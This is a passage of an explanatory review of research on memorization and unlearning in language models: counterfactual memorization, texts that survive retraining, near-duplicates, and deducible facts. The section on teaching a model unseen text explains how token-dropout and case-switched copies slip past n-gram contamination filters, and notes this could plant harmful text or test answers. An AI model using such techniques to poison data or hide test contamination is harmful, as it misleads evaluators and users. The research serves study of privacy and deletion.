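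Information theory measures the gap between a guess and certainty in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. To make a continuation of probability $p$ certain, a trace must supply $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.36 bits for the 25 tokens and about 33 bits for the digits. Suppose that after training on both documents, the model completes each of them 95% of the time. If $M$ is the chance of completing the whole continuation, the results are:

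| | 25 predictable tokens | Ten random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completion without the example | 0.78 | 0.0000000001 |
| Bits needed from a trace | 0.36 | 33 |
| Chance of completion with the example | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.17 | 0.95 |

Someone who tested only the trained model would find the two documents equally well memorized. Deleting the second removes the digits for practical purposes, but after the first is deleted, the model still completes the passage 78% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it would complete the passage every time, because the correct token is by far the most probable at each step. Under the per-token accuracy score that Zhang and colleagues used, the predictable passage would have a memorization of zero, because the model ranks every correct token first even without the first document.

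There is also a limit to how many bits a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and found that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the 1.6-billion-weight model that reproduced the Sixth Amendment could hold about 5.8 billion bits. It trained on about 34 billion tokens, which leaves roughly 0.17 bits per token. The model could store more than a hundred million ten-digit numbers, but not the details of most of its training text, so it has to predict most text from patterns that many documents share.

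### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Researchers have also tried to sort recited text by its probable source without retraining anything. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, did this for Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. Their test of memorization was verbatim completion, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, and they put each memorized passage into one of three categories:

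- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences.
- Reconstruction covers passages that repeat a short pattern or count upward, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection covers everything else, meaning rare passages that fit neither pattern.

The names come from everyday descriptions of human memory. People recite what they have heard many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and sometimes recollect something they came across only once.

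Recitation made up most of the memorized text in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized passages in the 70-million-weight model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-weight model. Reconstruction barely grew, so even the smallest model could continue a simple list almost as well as the largest. Prashanth and colleagues also found that an unpredictable prompt made exact recall more likely, except for reconstruction. They argue that an unusual opening works as an index to a passage because it often has only one continuation in the data. This is the closest thing in an ordinary language model to the index that De Brigard assigns to the hippocampus, although the prompt has to supply it.

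Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for reconstruction is narrow, covering only templates based on repetition or counting. Much of the code in the recollection category follows familiar patterns that the rule does not cover, and much of the prose is legal or religious text that differs slightly in translation or numbering from more common versions. The 11.34% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the largest model retained from a few exposures. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tests versions of the taxonomy with a separate class for guesses.

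A study of rare passages suggests that the true figure could be far lower. For *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) read the passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could recite even though they were rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% were number sequences or repetitions, and the remaining 8% combined common patterns in a way the prompt specified. Only the 17% clearly fits the rule that Prashanth and colleagues used. In some cases, the model could already produce a passage before it was trained on it.

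### What sets off verbatim recall

Huang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to study what happens inside a model when it recites something, which counting copies cannot show. They continued training a partly trained Pythia model in two separate runs on the same data. In one run, they inserted passages published after the original data was collected, repeating each at a fixed interval. The control run omitted these passages. They also inserted scrambled versions, with the same tokens in random order.

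After a single insertion, the 6.9-billion-weight model could recite only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage at most, on average, and about 5 of a scrambled one. It recited less when each training batch contained more passages, and Pythia's original batches were eight times as large as the batch that produced the 12-token result. With repetition, models that were better at predicting language in general recited longer stretches, and in all but one comparison they recited more of the ordinary passages than of the scrambled ones. If the models recalled text mainly by looking up a copy under a unique label, scrambled passages should have been at least as easy to recite, since their odd combinations of tokens make excellent labels.

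Huang and colleagues next tested what the recited tokens depend on. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called an internal state. The researchers replaced one of these states with a state computed from random text and checked whether the next recited token changed. If the prompt had retrieved a stored passage as a unit, replacing its states should have affected every later token. No internal state of the prompt contained the whole passage, and many tokens did not depend on the prompt at all. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket, and the object of a sentence on its verb, as they would in any text.

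In their final experiment, the researchers copied internal states from the model that had trained on the recited passages into the control model, which had not, using versions with 160 million weights. Without any copying, the control correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens from those passages. The sample included scrambled text, which general knowledge cannot help predict, so the share for ordinary prose was presumably higher. For the tokens it got wrong, copying states could make the control produce the next one or two recited tokens, but almost never four in a row.

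Huang and colleagues could then check how much of the computation depended on weights that the inserted passages had changed. In most layers, when copying a component's output into the control model made it produce the right token, copying only the component's input also worked more than half the time. In those cases, the control model did the rest of the computation with its own weights, which had been trained on other text. In a few early layers, copying only the input worked just 30% of the time or so, and they think those layers probably store details of the passages.

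This resembles the Spens and Burgess model, which needed to store only a few surprising phrases because the language model could generate the rest. In Pythia, however, the stored part is spread over weights that the model also uses for other things. A model retrained without a passage loses whatever that passage added to the weights, but it keeps the mechanisms that supplied the brackets and the objects of verbs.

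### Estimating the split without retraining

Training 400 copies of a large modern model is impractical, but two approaches keep the logic of counterfactual memorization and need less computation. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models, one trained with an example and one without, gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes its baseline from the trained model's own performance on unseen strings about as frequent as the example, rather than from a retrained model.

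Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use only the finished model and a sample of its training data. They split a passage into an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$. The usual test counts the passage as memorized if $P(s \mid p)$, the probability of the continuation given the opening, is high. But a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. So they also require the continuation to be much more likely after its own opening than after other text:

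$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

To estimate $P(s)$, they take thousands of random passages $q_1, \dots, q_c$ from the training data, compute the probability of $s$ after each, and average:

$$P(s) \approx \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)$$

The threshold $m$ is how likely a leak must be to matter, and $n$ is set to the average ratio for text that language models can easily predict.

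To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 passages from Wikipedia articles and retrained a small model, with 124 million weights, without each passage in turn. The ratio and counterfactual memorization had a correlation of 0.71. That is good enough for ranking passages by risk, which is how they recommend using the metric, but 50 passages and one small model are limited evidence for any more precise use.

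They then applied the metric to two older model families, LLaMA and OPT. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the passages that the usual test counted as memorized failed the new one. Failure rates were highest for names of people, places and organisations. At the other extreme, a line of structured data ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had a ratio of 4,052. Among passages known to occur exactly once in the training data, about 40% of those that the usual test flagged still failed the new one.

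The ratio separates continuations that are common everywhere from those tied to a particular opening, which is not quite the same as separating general knowledge from a trace. The 25 predictable tokens in the invented example need only 0.36 bits from a trace, but they would be extremely unlikely after a random passage. Their ratio would therefore be enormous, and the metric could count them as memorized. A list that counts upward has the same problem, because "0xf3" is rare in general but nearly certain after "0xf1" and "0xf2". Setting $n$ from text that is easy to predict only partly corrects for this, so the metric may miss much of the reconstruction.

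Prashanth and colleagues found that larger models recollect a growing share of rare passages, whereas Tiwari and colleagues found that the share passing their test generally falls as models grow. Both can be true, because a rare passage may still have a common continuation. The passages that Huang and colleagues read by hand are consistent with this explanation. Larger models complete more text that was rare in their training data, much of which they seemingly could have predicted.

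### Separating memorized from general computation

If some weights mostly serve recitation and others serve many kinds of text, researchers might be able to tell them apart directly. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Moving them in a direction that many passages rely on raises the loss for all of those passages, so the average loss over the data rises steeply. If the direction mainly helps the model recite one passage, the loss rises sharply for that passage but hardly at all for others, so the average stays nearly flat.

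Researchers split the weights in three layers of OLMo-2 into directions and removed the flat ones. Before the edit, this open model with 7 billion weights completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, compared with 3.4% afterwards. The figure fell less for famous historical quotations, to 16.1%, perhaps because quotations that appear in many documents are partly stored in the shared directions. The edit also made ordinary text somewhat harder for the model to predict.

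The edit impaired some abilities more than others. The model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, but only 74–86% on questions that required it to supply facts itself and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Factual accuracy hardly fell for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. Merullo and colleagues conclude that there is a spectrum from recitation to reasoning, with facts and arithmetic in between. They leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or needs narrowly specialized weights to do them precisely.

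Other researchers have stopped recitation by disabling much smaller parts. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how each stage of Pythia's training affected passages it later recited. For passages with more than five copies, training on other text kept undoing what the model had learned, so it needed repeated exposure to them. Recitation of passages with five copies or fewer relied on changes that training on other text hardly disturbed. When they set a tiny fraction of the weights in a one-billion-weight model to zero, it recited almost none of the sampled passages, and the smaller edits had little effect on other text. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head, a component that draws on earlier tokens, was enough. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reduces recitation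 by removing attention heads.

This need not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that memorized information is spread widely, because a part that recitation needs is not necessarily where the passages are stored, just as breaking a record player doesn't erase the records. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the attention head is a mechanism that many memorized passages share. Their measure is also strict, since one wrong token among 32 counts as failure. A model that had a 90% chance of getting each token right after an edit would complete the whole passage only about 3% of the time. Even without an edit, they could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized, probably because small numerical differences between computers had changed a few tokens.

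## Text that survives retraining without it

A model can complete some texts almost as easily without their own training example as with it. The Sixth Amendment passage comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues measured how common such texts are.

### Deleting recited passages

The researchers trained four GPT-2 models, an older and fairly small design of language model, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The smallest had about 300 million weights and the largest 2.8 billion. To collect recited passages, they tested each model for verbatim completion on the first 50 tokens of every training document. The 1.6-billion-weight model, which they used for most of their tests, recited 151,598 passages.

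To delete these, software slid a 50-token window along the training data and removed the window wherever it matched a recited passage. The weakest filter required all 50 tokens to be identical. Stricter filters required only a shared n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive tokens, with n set to 20, 10 or 5. For each filter, the researchers trained a new model on what was left and gave it the same 25-token prompts. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model:

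| Run of tokens that triggers deletion | Training data kept | Deleted passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

Tightening the filter from 50 tokens to 20 eliminates four fifths of the sequences that survive retraining and removes little more than half a percent of the data. Tightening it from 10 tokens to 5 eliminates only another 1.5% of the sequences, but raises the share of data removed from 1.6% to 31%.

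The 5-token filter deletes so much text because many runs of five tokens are ordinary English, such as "at the end of the". Each 50-token passage contains 46 such runs, so the filter searched for up to seven million of them, and a great many unrelated pages contained at least one. The recited passages add up to about 7.6 million tokens, but the filter deleted about 10.4 billion, or nearly 1,400 for every recited token. Someone deleting a single passage would lose far less. Dividing the deleted tokens equally among the passages gives about 69,000 each. The average would be higher if passages were deleted one at a time, because some windows match several passages, but even many times that amount is a tiny part of the 33.6 billion tokens. The trade-off therefore matters mainly to a developer who has to delete a lot of text at once.

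The share of lingering sequences varied little with model size. With exact deletion, it was 47.9% for the smallest model and between 40% and 41% for the other three. But larger models reproduce more training text before deletion, so the number of lingering sequences nearly doubled, from about 37,000 in the smallest model to about 72,000 in the largest. Sequences of 100 tokens lingered about as often as those of 50.

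These figures count only perfect completions. Allowing up to five token edits raises the share for exact deletion from 40% to 54%, and allowing up to ten raises it to 61%. A publisher who objects to copying would probably care about many of those near misses too. Under the 5-token filter, allowing up to ten edits raises the share only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

### Luck in retraining

Training is partly random, so Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-weight model five times on the data left by the exact filter. Between 39.6% and 43.6% of the deleted sequences lingered in each run, but they were not always the same ones. Only 22.6% lingered in all five runs, a little over half as many as in a typical run.

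A developer who deletes a passage, retrains once and finds that the new model can't complete it may have gotten that result by chance. Another model trained on the same data might complete the passage. The formal definition of exact unlearning allows for this variation because it compares the range of models that training could produce, but the developer releases only one of them.

Randomness may also explain part of the drop from 100% to 40%. The passages made the list because one particular model completed them, and a second model trained on the full data would presumably fail on some of them too. Comparing the new model with 100% therefore makes deletion look more effective than it was.

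### What the surviving passages contained

Judging by the paper's random sample, most of the passages that survived exact deletion are text that websites reuse. One is a notice on a genealogy site that the AncientFaces community maintains the family history of the Newland surname. Another has nearly the same wording for the surname Mienert-barth. The retrained model had never trained on that exact Newland passage, but the site has similar pages for many other families and the prompt contained the name, so the model only had to copy the name into a sentence it had already learned.

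One passage that survived the 20-token filter follows a template but also requires a unit conversion. It comes from a table of facts about Wampsville, a village in New York. The prompt ends by giving the total area as 1.0 square mile. The model adds that this is 2.6 square kilometres, then gives the same two figures for the land area. It would have learned the conversion from text about other places of that size, and a place with almost no lakes or rivers has about the same land area as total area.

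As the filters became stricter, counting and repetition replaced quotations and reused sentences among the surviving texts. Survivors of the 5-token filter include the ten times table, the alphabet separated by dashes, and a page that numbers winter health myths without stating them. Another survivor, a list of American presidents with their terms of office, is harder to dismiss as a pattern. The prompt stops partway through John Adams's dates, and the retrained model finishes them and continues with Thomas Jefferson (1801–1809) and James Madison (1809–1817). Counting can't produce those names, so the model must have learned the order and the dates from text that shared no run of five tokens with any recited passage, perhaps because the dates were punctuated differently or given in full sentences.

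Liu and colleagues report no case of "creative generalization", their term for a completion that goes beyond reconstructing neighbouring text or continuing a recognisable pattern. The list of presidents probably fits their description, since something close to it must be common on educational pages. Still, their direct evidence is thin. Because the search took so much computation, they looked for neighbours, or near-copies, of only six lingering sequences in the training data, two for each filter except the 5-token one. They found neighbours for all six, but they counted any text within 20 edits of a 50-token passage. For a table of contents listing problems from a mathematics competition, one neighbour was a list of numbered articles. Their conclusion also covers only models with up to 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

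To check the shift towards patterns on a larger scale, they used three indirect measures of how many lingering sequences a model could produce without special knowledge of the passage:

- how many GPT-2 XL, an existing model of the same design trained on different data, also completed word for word
- how many a new model completed after training on a separate part of the same web collection
- how many Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, classified as simple patterns after seeing some labelled examples

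All three measures rose as the filter became stricter. The researchers acknowledge that none of them cleanly separates memorization from generalization. In one of their examples, the instructions for Gemini include a well-known internet text about reading words with scrambled letters. GPT-2 XL completes it perfectly, presumably because the text was in its training data too, so the first measure classifies it as a pattern, although the researchers labelled it as not a pattern. The second measure has the same weakness because two parts of one web collection are likely to quote the same famous texts.

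### A replication with a higher figure

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match experiment as one of ten that they ran in a single training run, each changing a small part of the data. They trained a version of OLMo-2 with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. To choose the passages, they took a copy of the original OLMo-2 model saved after 90,000 training steps and picked 1,000 that it could complete, again with 25 tokens of prompt and 25 of continuation. They replaced all the training text that contained any of these passages word for word, and checked that the other nine experiments had not put any back. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. (A supplement to the paper puts the figure more loosely, at above 60%.)

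This replication includes something close to the missing baseline. The original model, which did train on the passages, completed fewer of them at other checkpoints than at the one Bordt and Pawelczyk had used to choose them. The retrained model's 74.4% should therefore be compared with a figure somewhat below 100%, which means deletion had even less effect than it seems.

Neither exact matching nor model size can explain why so many more passages survived than the 40% in the earlier experiment. Both experiments used exact matching, which helps explain why both figures are high, and their models were almost the same size.

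The choice of passages probably partly explains why text survives retraining without it. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that many of the passages their model reproduced were software licences and other boilerplate, such as an Apache licence notice that begins "Copyright 2013". An exact filter that deletes this notice leaves the otherwise identical ones for 2012 and 2014, and a model that has learned those will still complete the 2013 version.

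The number of passages deleted may matter as much. Liu and colleagues deleted all 151,598 passages they had found their model reciting at once. If the model recited both the Newland page and the Mienert-barth page, both were deleted. The OLMo-2 experiment removed only 1,000 passages, so most passages closely resembling a deleted one stayed in the data, including some the model had also memorized. The OLMo-2 data was also six times as large, so it could contain more near-copies of any given text, and the model trained on about 140 tokens per weight instead of 21. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try to separate these explanations, which would take several more training runs.

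Neither figure is an estimate of how often an ordinary deletion request would fail, partly because few people ask a developer to delete a software licence. Both experiments also began with passages that a model could already recite, and models mostly recite text that appears many times in their training data. A private letter that appears there once would usually not be among those passages, and if a model did recite it, deleting it from the data would probably stop the model from reciting it.

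### How near-copies add up

The deletion experiments show that near-copies are enough to keep a text in a model, but not how much each one contributes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured each near-copy's contribution in *Mosaic Memory* while working on copyright traps, made-up sentences that an author hides in their work to find out later whether a developer trained on it. A trap works best if it appears many times, but developers usually remove repeated text before training (deduplication), which can remove the traps. So the researchers tried fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with a few words changed.

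They wrote 100 traps of about 100 tokens each, hid each one ten times in its own book, and further trained an existing model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. One of the ten copies was the original, and the other nine had some tokens replaced at random places. To see how well the model had memorized a trap, they compared how predictable the trap was to that model and to a second model. They scored this test by how often it would rank a trap that was in the books above one that wasn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

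The score was 0.59 with a single copy and 0.90 with ten exact copies. Replacing four tokens in each of the nine extra copies lowered it only to 0.87, so the altered copies gave about nine tenths of the benefit of exact ones. With 32 tokens replaced, about a third of the trap, the score was still 0.68. This is a much weaker form of memorization than word-for-word completion, and Shilov and colleagues do not claim that their model could recite the traps. But it shows the model combining what several slightly different texts have in common.

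Many deduplication tools, like the exact filter in the deletion experiment, delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Four replacements spread evenly through the trap were enough to get past such a tool. In the Pile, a large public collection of training text, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of sequences with exact duplicates also had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced. For one in ten, there were as many near-copies as exact copies.

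In the version later published in *Nature Communications*, Shilov and de Montjoye report that a fuzzy duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, and that this effect depends mostly on shared wording rather than shared meaning. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), changing 10% of a text leaves 60–80% of its effect, and a text with half its content changed still contributes. If wording matters this much, a close paraphrase left in the data should do little to help a model recite the original, though it may still teach the model everything the original said.

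### Teaching a model a text it has never seen

Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, fine-tuned existing models on altered copies (trained them a little further on a small dataset), and checked whether the models could complete the originals. The three main texts, each about 250 tokens long, were part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post about tokens, and a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip. The researchers made 2,000 altered copies of each. The models came from the Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 families and had 0.5 to 9 billion weights.

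The first method cut the text into overlapping chunks. Each training example had one chunk in its proper position and random tokens everywhere else. With 25-token chunks, the models mostly failed to complete the text, and with 100-token chunks only some succeeded. A filter that checks for 50 matching tokens would also easily find a 100-token chunk, since it is an exact excerpt. The researchers think the method worked poorly because most of each example was random tokens.

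Token dropout worked far better. Each copy covers the whole text, but with a different set of tokens replaced by random ones. Even when each token had a 50% chance of being replaced, the smallest model completed the social media post word for word. The copies look mostly like gibberish to a person, but the correct token appears at each position in about 1,000 of the 2,000 copies, while the replacements are scattered over the whole vocabulary. The model only has to learn the most common token at each position, although about half of the tokens before it are also random.

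This result is a problem for goldfish loss, a proposed protection against memorization that leaves some tokens of each text out of the loss so that the model never learns the whole text. If the data contains several versions of the text and training skips different tokens in each, the model can learn the tokens skipped in one version from another.

The third method randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. A person can still read "THIS Is A stRing", but the software splits it into different tokens from "This is a string", so the copies share almost no runs of four tokens with the original. This generally worked too, although the researchers ignored case when scoring the output. A model trained on copies with 90% of the letters switched might complete the text in all capitals. Combining case switching with dropout made the task harder, especially for small models.

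In all of these tests, larger models tended to succeed more often. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the most advanced models should be even better at assembling a text from altered copies. But in the deletion experiment, the share of lingering sequences did not grow with model size. One possible reason is that larger models also reproduce more text that has no near-copies, and deleting those passages from the training data does stop models from reproducing them.

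How well the copies evade detection depends on the rule. In the version of dropout that replaces each token with a 50% chance, a particular run of ten tokens survives intact in one copy out of 1,024, or about two copies in 2,000. A filter that looks for a shared run of ten tokens would therefore find some of the copies, but one that looks for a shared run of 25 would almost certainly find none. Another version replaces tokens at regular intervals, which rules out any shared run longer than the interval.

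People are unlikely to publish 2,000 scrambled copies of a blog post by accident. The researchers made the copies from the original text, so in a sense they put that text into the data themselves. They suggest that someone could do the same on purpose, to plant harmful text or to train a model on the answers to a test without leaving copies that a check would find. Such checks often look for shared runs of text. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of GPT-4 looked for runs of 50 characters and the developers of Llama 3 for runs of eight tokens.

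### Whether the texts were ever deleted

An obvious objection to the 40% figure is that most of these texts were never fully deleted. The researchers deleted some copies of the Sixth Amendment and left others, so it's no surprise that a model could still quote it. Liu and colleagues largely agree, and describe many of the lingering sequences as members of the training data under a different definition. The table also supports the objection, since a 20-token filter removes four fifths of the lingering sequences with little downside. Most of the 40% therefore reflects a poor search for copies, and is weak evidence of what a model can do without them.

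The objection is less convincing for the rest. No value of n finds every copy of a text and nothing else. If n is 50, one missing comma can hide a copy, and if n is 5, almost any new passage of English would count as part of the data because somebody has used one of its phrases before. Liu and colleagues also argue that a better measure of similarity wouldn't solve the problem, because any definition based on similarity ignores other information that reaches the model during training. That seems too pessimistic for the Sixth Amendment, since a search that tolerated a few edits would have found the version with the ellipsis. The argument is stronger for the scrambled copies and for the ten times table, which a model can continue from its knowledge of arithmetic even if no copy is left.

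Anyone who asks for a text to be deleted therefore has to say how similar another text must be to be deleted too. In slides for ICML, the machine-learning conference where they presented the paper, Liu and colleagues say that the definition should match the consequences people care about. If the concern is that a document was used without permission, deleting exact copies of it may be enough. If the concern is that the model can reproduce the text, the request has to cover near-copies, and the developer should test more than one retrained model, given how much the results vary between runs. In the paper, they also suggest treating a group of similar texts, instead of a single text, as the unit of data.

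Grouping texts this way can mean deleting documents that belong to other people. Suppose a member of the Newland family asks a developer to stop its model from reproducing the sentence about their surname. The model could still reproduce the sentence after the page was deleted, and there may be no other copy to find. The developer would have to delete the pages about all the other families, even though those pages don't mention the Newlands.

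## Facts that follow from the facts that remain

A model can sometimes state a deleted fact that no remaining document contains in any wording, because other facts imply it. Carlos's trip to Philadelphia was one case, and family relationships supply many more. Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and the training data also states that

- Camila is Wyatt's mother,
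- Xavier is Camila's husband,
- Ana is Wyatt's sister, and
- Xavier is Ana's father.

A mother's husband is normally her child's father, and a sister's father is normally her brother's father too. If we ignore stepfathers and half-sisters, the deleted fact follows from the two statements about Camila and again from the two about Ana. To block both routes, the developer has to delete one statement from each pair, which leaves four options:

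| Deleted along with the target | Left in the data |
|---|---|
| Camila is Wyatt's mother; Ana is Wyatt's sister | Xavier is Camila's husband; Xavier is Ana's father |
| Camila is Wyatt's mother; Xavier is Ana's father | Xavier is Camila's husband; Ana is Wyatt's sister |
| Xavier is Camila's husband; Ana is Wyatt's sister | Camila is Wyatt's mother; Xavier is Ana's father |
| Xavier is Camila's husband; Xavier is Ana's father | Camila is Wyatt's mother; Ana is Wyatt's sister |

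Every option removes two true facts that nobody asked to delete. Deleting both statements about either Wyatt or Xavier leaves that person with no relatives in the data. There is no logical reason to prefer one option to the other.

### Deep unlearning and minimal removed sets

The names Camila, Xavier and Wyatt come from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, who gave the problem a formal definition. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Wyatt, father, Xavier), and treat what the model knows as a set of triples, the knowledge base $K$. A rule set $R$ specifies which facts together imply another. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains $K$ and everything one can derive by applying the rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new. A method that removes the set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ if

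$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

If the method removes the target but the rules still lead back to it, the unlearning is superficial.

Deleting the whole knowledge base would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal removed set. Removing such a set deeply unlearns the target, but removing only part of it does not. In the family example, the target and the two facts in any row of the table form a minimal removed set. A target may have one minimal set of three facts and another of eight, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

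More facts often have to be deleted, because a deleted premise can also follow from other facts. If the data also states that Camila is Xavier's wife, deleting only "Xavier is Camila's husband" achieves nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore use a procedure that works backwards from the target. It lists every combination of facts that implies the target, makes sure that at least one fact from each combination is on the deletion list, and repeats this for every fact it adds. It then restores any fact that didn't need to be deleted. Because the procedure makes its choices at random, running it again can produce a different minimal set. For more than half of the facts in their data, it found between 6 and 17 such sets.

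### The price of removing one fact

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts. GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5 had fewer than 2 billion weights, and Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b had 7 and 8 billion. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, using four methods that adjust a trained model without retraining it. These included gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the target answer less probable, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a related method that limits how far the model drifts from the original.

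Each method received two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal removed set that the method removed, counting whichever minimal set it covered best. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still answers correctly. No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, where accuracy averaged 0.77 once recall was at least 0.8, so the model lost about 160 of the roughly 700 other facts when it was made to forget one.

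Even a method with a recall of 0.8 has not deeply unlearned the target, because deep unlearning requires removing at least one entire minimal set, which gives a recall of 1. In the family example, removing the target and "Camila is Wyatt's mother" gives a recall of two thirds, and the target still follows from the facts about Ana.

None of the 160 losses was logically necessary, because the accuracy score leaves out the minimal set. Blocking deduction requires removing that set, which can contain more than ten facts in this data. The 160 losses came from an imprecise method. A developer who retrained the model without the minimal set should avoid most of them, though Wu and colleagues did not try this. In practice, deleting whole documents that state the facts in the minimal set would also remove the other information in those documents.

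When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on family relationships to their closeness to the target. The question format may also have contributed. The model answers questions like "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" with one of eleven family words, so training it not to answer "Father" for one pair of people could make it less likely to say "Father" for any pair.

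### Real facts and uncertain inferences

The invented families came with exact rules, and the researchers had trained the models to know every fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used real facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. A model may know such facts only partly, and they may support a conclusion without proving it.

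To test whether a model has unlearned a target, their software starts from the target's subject and prompts the model to say whether various related facts are true. It keeps each fact to which the model answers "Yes" with enough confidence, then repeats the process for the people, places or things mentioned in that fact, following chains of up to three facts. The kept facts form a graph, with the model's confidence recorded for each. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rates from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from the graph alone.

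Unlearning looked less effective by this measure than when the researchers considered only the target fact. In most settings the effectiveness score was at least 20% lower, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. For example, one model lost much of its confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the deleted fact from these.

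Those percentages exaggerate the problem, because many of the methods had hardly worked to begin with. When Wei and colleagues presented the targets to the Llama model as sentences, no method scored above 0.211 out of 1 even on the target alone. One method's score fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a 74% reduction. A version of NPO that they trained with multiple-choice questions is more informative. Accounting for indirect inference lowered its score modestly, from 0.690 on the target alone to 0.585 with the graph, and the model gave the same answers as before to about 94% of questions about neighbouring facts.

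The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets. The students sometimes missed routes through graphs of 50 to 100 facts, and the judge sometimes missed an inference with several steps. Both the students and the judge were rating how plausible a conclusion was as well as whether the facts proved it. For example, an architect's known work with a property company suggests, but doesn't prove, that the architect designed a particular building the company owns. Enough weak hints of this kind can make a conclusion nearly certain.

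### Choosing which facts to cut

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method for choosing among the options that deep unlearning leaves open. DUMIC first searches for chains of facts connecting the target's subject to its object. It prompts the model for facts about the subject and notes the people and things in the answer. It also decodes names that the answer left out from the model's internal states, then continues the search from all of these. Next, another model discards chains that do not support the target. DUMIC keeps only facts that the original model answers correctly and with enough confidence.

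Finally, DUMIC finds the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain and has the lowest total confidence, where confidence is how sure the model is of each fact. This is the minimum cut problem from graph theory. Suppose the model has confidence 0.9 that Camila is Wyatt's mother, 0.6 that Xavier is Camila's husband, 0.8 that Ana is Wyatt's sister and 0.7 that Xavier is Ana's father. The four rows of the earlier table then have totals of 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3, so DUMIC would delete the two facts about Xavier. This method favors keeping the facts the model is surest of, which may not be the ones that matter most to people. Models are probably less sure of facts about obscure people, so DUMIC may tend to delete those.

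Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter novels, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. They chose 100 targets for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. For Qwen, adding the facts chosen by the minimum cut increased the forget set from 100 facts to 236, and adding every supporting fact that the search had found increased it to 616. The numbers for Gemma were similar. These are the results for a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should keep:

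| Facts to forget | Qwen: chains disrupted | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: chains disrupted | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

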